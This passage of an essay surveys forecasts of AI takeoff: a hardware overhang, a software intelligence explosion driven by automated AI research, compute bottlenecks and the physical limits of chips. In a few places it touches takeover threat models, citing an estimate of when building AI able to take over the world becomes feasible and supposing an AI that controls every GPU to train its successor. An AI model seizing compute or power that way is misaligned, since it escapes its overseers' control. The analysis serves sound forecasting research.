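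In some respects deep learning looks like the hardware-last case. Developers have kept buying more compute to train better models, mostly by raising their budgets. Chan and colleagues note that leading AI companies are now spending more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. This spending would be hard to explain if chips were plentiful and only ideas were scarce, though it doesn't prove that every training run is as large as its developer can afford.

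With deep learning, a developer who could barely afford the first human-level AI could still have room for a second, contrary to the 2010 argument, because training a model takes far more computing than running a copy of it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of text, and running the model takes about two. Whatever the model's size, a developer who trains on 20 trillion tokens for 100 days could therefore use the same chips to process about 60 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 600 billion a day.

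If a researcher's day of work takes 500,000 tokens, the chips used to train the model could alone run 1.2 million AI researchers. In practice the number would be lower, because chips work less efficiently when they generate text and agents have to read a great deal. But a developer that had just strained its budget to train one model would still have a very large AI workforce.

The estimate of about 20 million from Chan and colleagues is higher because it counts everything a leading developer uses for inference. It assumes that AI reaches expert level at AI research and costs no more to run than today's systems. Such companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The supplementary materials give the calculation:

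10^13 tokens a day ÷ 5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day = 2 × 10^7 researchers

The first number is an estimate of what OpenAI could generate. The second is the average output of models on an AI research benchmark in runs of up to eight hours. In the main text, they claim only "at least millions" of researchers, which matches the bottom of their range, 2 million.

The arithmetic is right, but the second number is weak. It measures how much text the models produced when they had up to eight hours, which isn't necessarily how much an AI would need to produce to do a top researcher's daily work. An expert-level system might also be larger and need more compute per token. And the calculation uses all of OpenAI's inference capacity, which currently serves customers. If these problems together made the estimate a hundred times too high, the developer would still have 200,000 AI researchers, many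 times its human research staff. The estimate would have to be 4,000 times too high for the AI workforce to be only as large as a staff of 5,000.

The central estimate can also be roughly compared with Sandberg's overshoot. If the chips behind it cost $10 billion, a round number for illustration, each worker would need $500 of hardware, and $1 million would run 2,000 workers. A factor of ten either way would put the overshoot between 200 and 20,000. The overshoot can't exceed 1 for hardware-limited emulation, but it reaches the billions and beyond in the extreme tail. Deep learning would fall in between, with an overhang large enough to matter even though hardware had been scarce all along.

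These chips already run cheaper and less capable versions of the same AI, though, so a developer who moved them to research would lose the revenue they earn. Losing that revenue is a much smaller obstacle than having to build a new data centre, and Shulman's point about server farms applies here, since a developer can reassign chips in days. But because some of the overhang is already in use before AI reaches human level, the arrival of human-level AI should be less abrupt than the 2010 argument implies. How much faster research would go with millions of such workers depends mainly on software.

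A deeper objection is that hardware and software have not developed independently, so neither simply arrives last. Chan and colleagues point out that compute and algorithms improved together, and that some algorithmic advances are worthwhile only at large scale. Their example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It gives large gains when trained with a lot of compute and fairly small ones otherwise, so researchers in 1990 would have had little reason to adopt it. Researchers may not find out that an idea is good until they have enough hardware to test it.

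Software progress also affects how much hardware exists. In Shulman and Sandberg's software-last case, chips keep improving for decades while AI disappoints, because other uses of computers pay for the progress. Today developers buy enormous numbers of chips specifically for AI. If AI had kept disappointing, most of those chips would not exist, and the overhang would be smaller. The overhang Chan and colleagues describe is therefore as large as it is partly because AI software already works quite well.

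This makes a long gap between the two ingredients less likely, but it doesn't rule one out. Some researchers think that today's methods will stop short of human level and that AI needs a major new idea. If they are right, and developers keep building data centres in the meantime, a huge stock of chips could already be in place when someone finds the idea. Someone who doubts current AI for this reason might reasonably expect a later takeoff, but has less reason to expect a slow or expensive one.

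## The view that better software is enough on today's chips

A developer that could run millions of AI researchers on chips it already owned would probably have many of them work on improving AI software. Each gain in efficiency would let the same chips run more researchers, who might find the next improvement sooner. If this cycle kept speeding up, it would produce a software-driven intelligence explosion. Much of the case comes from Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Its report *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that such an explosion is plausible even if the amount of hardware stays fixed from the day AI can do all AI research.

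### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the techniques that get more out of a finished model. In the chip technology loop, AI takes on the research done by companies such as Nvidia and designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and factories. The software loop has the shortest delays. AI will probably also take over software research first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies have plenty of data on how their own staff do it.

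Each later loop adds to the earlier ones, which gives three kinds of explosion:

| Kind | What AI has to automate | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | about 50% | about 12 orders of magnitude |
| AI-technology | AI and chip research | about 75% | about 18 |
| Full-stack | AI research, chip research and chip production | about 90% | about 23 |

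The probabilities are rough guesses that leave out regulation and conflict. The last column is an estimate of how far each explosion could go before reaching physical limits. For software, Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 operations to train, while a human learns with about 10^24. Matching human learning would improve efficiency by five orders of magnitude, and they guess that another seven are possible. A jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 has recently taken about three orders of magnitude, so all twelve would equal about four such jumps.

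Only the software explosion could happen without new hardware, but it might stall early. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software quickly improves by three orders of magnitude, then progress slows and can accelerate further only once AI improves and builds chips.

### Returns to research effort

As AI software improves, researchers use up the easy ideas, and each further improvement takes more work. The AI workforce has to grow fast enough to make up for this. Whether it does depends on the returns to research effort, r, defined so that doubling all the research ever done on AI software makes that software 2^r times as efficient.

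Suppose researchers never duplicate each other's work. If r = 2, doubling the total amount of research makes the software four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers. Doubling the research again takes twice as much work, but four times as many researchers finish it in half the time. If r = 0.5, the software becomes only 1.4 times as efficient, so the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as long and progress slows. If r = 1, every doubling takes the same time.

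Chan and colleagues write the process as

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where A is software quality and E is research labour. A higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that r = λ/β is above 1.

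Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by counting papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications, and measured results using existing estimates of how fast each field's software had improved. The values of λ and β that best fitted both gave central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models had the highest estimate, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields included values well below 1.

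Counting language research papers misses a lot. For example, language models use residual connections, an idea that owes much to computer vision, but the count excludes vision papers. Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. On a logarithmic scale, compute grew by about 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, total inputs grew by about 1.15 a year. That implies an r of 1.1/1.15, just under 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and colleagues, has a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

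### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues averaged the three estimates from paper counts, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before, and after eight or nine doublings progress is ten times as fast. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is about the recent pace. Nine doublings therefore take

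4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

This result depends on r staying at about 1.4 while software becomes some 500 times better, and on nothing else holding research back. The λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, when in practice some of them would duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio r is more reliable than its parts. With the same r, the speed-up would take about 23 months if λ were 1, and about 32 months if λ were 0.7, which allows for a good deal of duplicated work. That is slower but still fast. However, the calculation could overstate these times, because it starts from today's pace and ignores any immediate jump from adding millions of AI researchers.

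Training time may be a bigger problem. By the end of the 17 months, software quality would double about every two weeks, but a leading training run can take three months or more. Developers would need to make training much faster, or get most of their gains by improving models they had already trained. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either approach could achieve.

The estimates of r also come from years when compute was growing rapidly. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips, in which case r would be lower if the number of chips were fixed. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including those would raise r.

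### How much of the work AI already does

The 17-month calculation starts from full automation, which hasn't happened yet. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Since research involves much more than code, the second figure is probably a better guide to how close full automation is. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), Anthropic staff sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. Outsiders can't check the ratings because Anthropic published only the totals.

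AI still fails at some of this work. GPT-6 could not complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers solve in hours or days. Chan and colleagues extend recent trends and tentatively expect that by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects lasting months.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate whether partial automation is already enough for AI progress to accelerate without more chips or staff. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For progress to accelerate this way, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest the gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), an AI evaluation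 group, two of them describe the calculation as very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In Tadepalli's model, takeoff does not require full automation, but AI must improve in both efficiency (how much work a chip can do on tasks AI can already handle) and capability (the share of research tasks AI can handle). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks. Treating research labour as a single quantity hides this distinction, because it implies that enough first-year students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

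Both kinds of returns have to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability, from the growing length of the tasks AI can complete, but only 1.07 for efficiency. The model produced an explosion in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency is improving. The model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments.

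### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A million extra researchers might therefore have to wait for the same chips.

Whether better software is enough on today's chips depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute and labs respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a lab can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, like bakers and ovens, and adding only one soon stops helping.

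The standard formula for research effort F, with research compute K and labour L, is

F = [γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where γ is the weight on compute. When σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows. F then approaches a ceiling that depends only on compute. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculated how fast progress could become with unlimited labour and today's compute, if the two inputs now matter equally:

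| Elasticity σ | Maximum speed compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

Estimates from the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. One estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit AI progress to five or six times today's pace.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* how the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight, 1 − γ, has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, new ideas have to get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

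Even in the middle case, where compute has Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds weight, r would have to be above 3, and all their central estimates are lower. Greenblatt and Mallen, who study AI safety, are more optimistic. Greenblatt guesses that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly, which would give compute a weight of 0.4 and lower the threshold for r to about 1.7. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r is above 1.7 for language models but below it for computer vision.

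### One dataset, two opposite answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and labs used far more of it per employee. The strength of that response gives σ:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

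Here H is the number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The estimate was 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute, K, with the number of experiments a lab could run near the scale of its largest models. They define this number as E = xK/T, where T is the compute used for training and x is how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a test a thousandth of the size is just as informative, x is 1,000. Training runs grew so quickly that a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute got cheaper. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

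The two versions differ on how better software affects experiments. Suppose a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality. A lab that can learn from models of that quality can run twice as many experiments. But the lab can also use the algorithm to train a better frontier model on its existing chips. If it has to test new ideas near that new frontier, it can run no more experiments than before. AI researchers could avoid this limit by getting better at learning from small experiments, which would raise x.

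Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu did not have figures for each lab's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds K/T constant, and they acknowledge that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that year which implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did.

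The more optimistic result is fragile too, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. Even 0.89 would allow progress to become around 300 times as fast as today under Davidson's assumption of equal weights, so limited compute might not slow it much at first. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Davidson's replies

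Davidson thinks studies of manufacturing probably exaggerate the bottleneck. They typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while a software explosion would increase research labour by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not faster or cleverer ones, and often look at effects within a year or so. Given longer, a factory with too many workers can reorganise to make better use of them, and fast-thinking AI might reorganise research in days or weeks.

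There may also be ways to improve AI that need little compute. Researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early or improve the tools around an existing model. A shortage of compute would stop an intelligence explosion only if it blocked all of these routes.

Davidson answers the frontier-experiment problem with a historical argument. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. If these experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This would be strong evidence if the number of possible experiments fell within the leading labs, but one commenter pointed out that a lab could have kept its number steady by spending more, and Davidson was not confident that it had fallen.

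In the same discussion, Greenblatt imagined a lab with OpenAI's chips but with employees who think ten times more slowly, the best of whom is only as good as OpenAI's median employee. He argued that this lab would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI. Faster and better researchers should therefore speed up progress today, unless current researchers happen to be at exactly the level where speed and skill stop mattering. Davidson considered this probably the best argument against the frontier-experiment version, but not a decisive one. In the slow lab, chips might sit idle because nobody had time to use them, whereas today's researchers keep asking for more chips.

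Overall, Davidson thought σ was most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute makes little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Davidson put the chance of a software explosion at 10% to 40%, where an explosion means that effective compute grows by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. That definition is demanding, since the 17-month speed-up that Chan and colleagues describe involves less than three orders of magnitude.

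### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He doubts that growth could stay fast for long enough. He says such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that past acceleration isn't enough. For example, a 1960 model fitted world population growth with a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect the population to level off.

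Thorstad also argues that ideas get harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks slow progress further. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Chalmers's argument that smarter designers will produce proportionally smarter machines rests largely on one example, the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Even if that comparison is right, it comes from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained.

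Diminishing returns alone don't defeat the software case, because r already accounts for them. At r = 1.4, ideas keep getting harder to find, but the AI workforce grows fast enough to more than compensate. It is harder to show that r would stay at 1.4. Economists have mostly tested these models on economies growing by a few per cent a year, and nobody has observed what happens when the research workforce grows a hundredfold in a few months. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A tenfold speed-up for a year or two is therefore easier to defend than the sustained explosion Thorstad attacks.

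Greater efficiency is also different from greater intelligence. Thorstad cites a survey which found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil-reservoir modelling improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially. Similarly, by Forethought's own figures, a trillionfold increase in effective compute would be worth only four jumps the size of those between GPT generations.

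### What each answer would mean for hardware

If labour can replace compute and r stays above 1, the early part of a takeoff depends on the chips already installed and hardly at all on what replaces them. A speed-up that takes 17 months would be the same if silicon stopped improving tomorrow or optical computers arrived ten years late. It could also require little new capital. Better hardware would matter later, once software had little room left to improve.

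If experiments have to grow with frontier models, hardware matters much more, but cheaper chips would not automatically remove the bottleneck. A lab that could afford ten times as much compute would get ten times as many experiments only if it kept its frontier training runs the same size. If it also made those runs ten times as large, it would have a better model but no more near-frontier experiments. The forecast would then depend on how fast the lab could add chips and how it divided them between research and training. Hardware that finished each training run sooner could help whether or not experiments have to grow, since many of them have to run one after another.

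If σ is in Davidson's preferred range, software would drive the early acceleration, and compute would begin to limit it after several orders of magnitude. New substrates would then affect how far takeoff goes much more than how it starts.

A takeoff on existing kinds of chips also doesn't require a full software explosion. Automation could give software progress a single large boost that later fades, or a developer could buy much more of the world's existing chip output. Assuming AI surpasses top human experts before 2040, Greenblatt and Mallen give a 75% chance that building AI powerful enough to plausibly take over the world will become feasible before AI has increased chip production more than tenfold above trend. Greenblatt put the chance of a self-accelerating software explosion at only about 50%.

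## The view that the physical limits of silicon will hold takeoff back

If AI has depended on better chips all along, and chips are about to stop improving, AI may stall before it can automate its own research. Tim Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) makes the best-known recent case for this. Dettmers works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, and is known for getting large models to run with fewer bits per number, so he knows the hardware well. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task people can, but Dettmers thinks the definition should include physical work too.

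### "Computation is physical"

Dettmers complains that people who forecast superintelligence treat computing as an abstract idea. A real chip has to bring information together from different places and then combine it. Smaller transistors have greatly reduced the resources needed to combine information. Bringing it together is harder, and by his account the resources needed grow with the square of the distance. For example, a chip has several caches, which are small memories that hold data close to the arithmetic circuits. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest one but are slower because the data has further to travel. He says a designer could easily build a chip capable of 10^19 operations per second, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

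He thinks GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Since then they have improved through features that engineers can add only once, such as special circuits for matrix multiplication, faster memory, and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. His research suggests that number formats are now about as small as is useful, so a further change would either save memory but slow the arithmetic, or speed up the arithmetic but use more memory. He expects improvements in how chips are connected within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

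Dettmers links the limits of chips to AI progress through a rule he sees in many fields, that linear progress needs exponential resources. While GPUs were improving exponentially, developers could make steady progress at a roughly steady cost. Without that improvement, each further step costs several times as much as the last, and he gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years". He doesn't think superintelligent AI could find a way round this, because he considers the transformer close to physically optimal and sees little room left to improve GPUs.

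### Why moving data costs so much

The physics behind the first part of the argument is sound. To send a bit along a wire, a chip has to charge the wire, which takes an energy of

E = ½CV²

where V is the voltage and C the capacitance, which grows with the wire's length. On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 × 10^−12 farads per centimetre, and that figure has hardly changed in twenty years. At 0.7 volts, moving one bit a centimetre takes about 0.5 picojoules (a picojoule, pJ, is 10^−12 joules). Moving a 32-bit number that far can take 16 pJ, about twelve times what a recent chip needs to multiply two such numbers.

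Fetching the number from a separate memory chip is worse still. Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, collected measurements for an older manufacturing process (45 nanometres) and a newer one (7 nanometres):

| Operation | 45 nm | 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Add two 32-bit integers | 0.1 pJ | 0.03 pJ |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 pJ | 1.31 pJ |
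| Read 64 bits from ordinary memory | 1,300–2,600 pJ | about 1,300 pJ |
| Read 64 bits from high-bandwidth memory | | 250–450 pJ |

Reading from ordinary memory once took at least 350 times as much energy as a multiplication. It now takes about 1,000 times as much, because only arithmetic became more efficient. Lee and Bruck expect the ratio to reach 3,000 by 2030 and warn that physics may cap the growth of AI. Lee works for the memory maker SK Hynix.

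These ratios make the problem look worse than it is, because a chip can use a number many times after fetching it once. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, or 0.7 pJ each, which would be impossible if every operation had to fetch its own data from memory. Training allows a lot of reuse because the model processes many tokens at once.

A chip generating text for a single user does little arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that a model writes one token at a time and has to read its parameters from memory again for each one. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and needs about two operations per token, so the chip does about one operation per byte. Google's TPU v7 can do 2,300 × 10^12 operations a second but read only 7.37 × 10^12 bytes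 (Hennessy, 2026, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*), so it would have to do about 312 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Generating text for a single user would therefore use about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity.

The usual remedy is to serve several hundred users at once, so that each read of the parameters produces several hundred tokens. This works less well when conversations are long, because the chip must also store and read a separate record of each one, and models that reason at length make these records much bigger.

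The imbalance between computing speed and memory bandwidth has been growing. The TPU v2 of 2017 needed only 77 operations per byte. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. High-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips beside the processor, became about 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025. Ma and Patterson still see room for improvement with ordinary silicon. Stacks of flash memory could hold ten times as much as high-bandwidth memory, though they are slow to respond and wear out when rewritten often. Putting arithmetic circuits beneath the memory could cut the power needed to move data by a factor of two or three.

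### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads low-level GPU software work at Together AI, answered Dettmers within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises the reply. Fu points out that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that inference often uses less than 10%. Better software could therefore get far more out of existing chips. Fu also argues that current models are weak evidence of what current hardware can do, because developers trained them on older chips. The models available in December 2025 didn't yet reflect the newest clusters, with more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs.

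Raising utilisation in training from 20% to about 60%, the best rate that the magazine Asterisk reported for Nvidia's A100 chip, would make training about three times as fast. Perfect software would make it five times as fast, but nobody gets close to 100% utilisation. The 20% may also be too low. Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, calculates about 37% for DeepSeek-V3 from published data, and going from there to 60% would make training less than twice as fast.

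Inference seems to have more room for improvement, but much of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle while it waits for data from memory. This low utilisation is partly the problem Dettmers describes, and software can fix it only by reducing the amount of data the chip has to read. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, is more hopeful. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that designing models, software and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one, which would take nearly seven doublings. Dettmers would probably object that improvements to the same system overlap, so their gains seldom multiply in full.

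Fu's point about the lag is harder to answer. Even if no one ever designed a better GPU, models would keep improving for a while as developers put the latest ones to use. In a debate with Dettmers on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu also argued that AI agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels, the small and notoriously difficult programs that control how a chip does its calculations. Dettmers had written that superintelligence would not improve the systems that run AI by much.

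### Landauer's limit

A separate question is how much energy a computation needs at all. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 K,

E = 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules

One joule could therefore power about 3 × 10^20 erasures. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. The best chips perform about 10^13, so they could in theory become about three million times as efficient. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle exceed this limit.

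Ordinary chips will not get anywhere near Landauer's limit, because at that energy random heat would keep flipping the bits. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, put the practical minimum for a reliable switch at about 100 kT, or 4 × 10^−19 joules. The best transistors today use 3 to 5 × 10^−17 joules, which leaves room for a roughly 100-fold reduction. A multiplication also takes many switches, each of which has to charge wires.

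Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, tried to take all this into account. CMOS is the standard technology for silicon chips. They add the energy that the transistors use to the energy that the wires use:

E = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

Q is the energy per switch, N is the number of switches in a 4-bit operation, L is the average wire length, C is the capacitance per metre and V is the voltage. They put N between 30 and 3,000 and assume one wire per switch. With every input at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^−17 joules, so better transistors alone would save only half the energy.

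Their simulation, which draws its inputs at random, gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule for the limit. They assume that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The limit for 16-bit arithmetic is then 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the range is about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

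Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) gives a much lower estimate, with only about a factor of ten remaining for individual devices. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has been improving by 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, a factor of ten would last about seven years and a factor of 200 about sixteen. Neither estimate fits the claim that GPUs have already stopped improving, but under both, the trend would end within a few decades.

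The higher estimate is probably optimistic for AI specifically. Ho and colleagues counted only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and left out the longer connections to memory. If memory doesn't improve at the same pace, a chip could approach their limit and still use most of its energy moving data.

Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing, however. Running an H100 for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of what the chip cost in 2023. Ho and colleagues estimate that with all the energy the world used in 2021, a training run on chips at the limit of their efficiency could perform about 10^35 operations, ten billion times as many as GPT-4's training took. The price of chips and the time it takes to coordinate them are likely to limit developers before energy does.

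Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, studied the coordination problem. A model learns from one batch of data at a time, and must finish each layer of calculations within a batch before starting the next. To finish sooner, a developer can divide each step among more chips, but eventually the chips spend more time exchanging results than calculating. They found that utilisation in a three-month training run would start to fall above 10^28 operations. At the growth rate they assumed, developers would reach that size around the end of 2027, which is when Dettmers expected scaling to end.

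This is probably the best independent support for his date, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph don't expect scaling to stop there. Faster links that were already on sale could extend efficient training to about 10^30 operations. At about 10^31, which developers would reach around 2031, the delays would make a three-month run impossible. Wider models with fewer layers, or larger batches, could raise the limit again if researchers can make them work.

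### The 20-watt brain

A human brain uses about 20 watts, and a single H100 GPU uses 700. Some people conclude that computers are still far from matching the brain's efficiency, and others that minds far more efficient than ours must be possible. Jake Cannell, an engineer who has worked on GPU programming and neuroscience, argues against the claim about more efficient minds in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. "Foom" is a nickname for a takeoff that lasts only hours or days.

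Yudkowsky, whom Cannell quotes at length, thinks the brain wastes energy because a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of its fibres to recover after every signal. He estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. Neurons can also perform only about 100 steps in sequence each second, while a chip can perform a billion, and some problems take much less computation to solve in sequence than in parallel. Yudkowsky adds that general intelligence evolved recently, so the brain's "software" is probably less than 1% as efficient as it could be.

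Cannell replies that the brain performs perhaps 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 10^−13 joules each. A brain a million times as efficient would use about 10^−19 joules per operation. That is less than Mamaluy and colleagues' minimum for one reliable switch, and a synaptic operation does much more than flip a switch. Only reversible computers could go that low, and Cannell expects them to be impractically large, slow or fragile. As for speed, a chip with 100 billion transistors would leave nearly all of them idle if it worked through one step at a time, which is why AI runs on highly parallel chips. Evolution also tested neural network designs for half a billion years, and researchers have since arrived at similar ones, so Cannell doubts that anyone will suddenly find software that is many orders of magnitude better.

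How efficient the brain looks depends on what one counts as an operation:

| System | Energy per operation |
|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 7 × 10^−13 J |
| Brain, 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 W (Cannell) | 10^−13 J |
| Silicon at its limit, 16-bit (Ho and colleagues) | 3 × 10^−15 J |
| Brain, if its work equals 10^16 ordinary operations a second (Cannell) | 10^−15 J |
| Silicon at its limit, 4-bit (Ho and colleagues) | 2 × 10^−16 J |
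| Brain, 10^18 operations a second on 20 W (Lee and Bruck) | 2 × 10^−17 J |

At its limit, silicon doing 4-bit arithmetic could use about 500 times less energy per operation than the brain or ten times more, depending on how operations are counted. Sandia National Laboratories puts the practical limit for 8-bit arithmetic at about the energy the brain uses each time a synapse fires, which favours Cannell. But nobody knows how much ordinary arithmetic it takes to replace one synaptic event, so the energy figures can't settle the dispute.

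Cannell's case against a takeoff lasting days also depends on how many chips exist. When he wrote, the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, together capable of about 10^26 operations a day. If training a human-level AI took 10^26 operations and the next level took ten times as many, an AI that controlled every GPU in the world would still need ten days to train its successor. The Colossus 2 data centre alone now has more capacity than all those GPUs together, so the ten-day figure is out of date. Cannell also assumes that each round of improvement needs a new training run, but an AI could improve through better tools or further training of an existing model.

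His argument still makes a takeoff within hours look unlikely, because there would be no time to make new chips and software efficiency would have to improve enormously. It does not count against a takeoff that lasts a year or two. Even if the brain is as efficient as a physical device can be, there may be more efficient ways to train it. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and Forethought lists better learning data as one reason to expect large gains in software.

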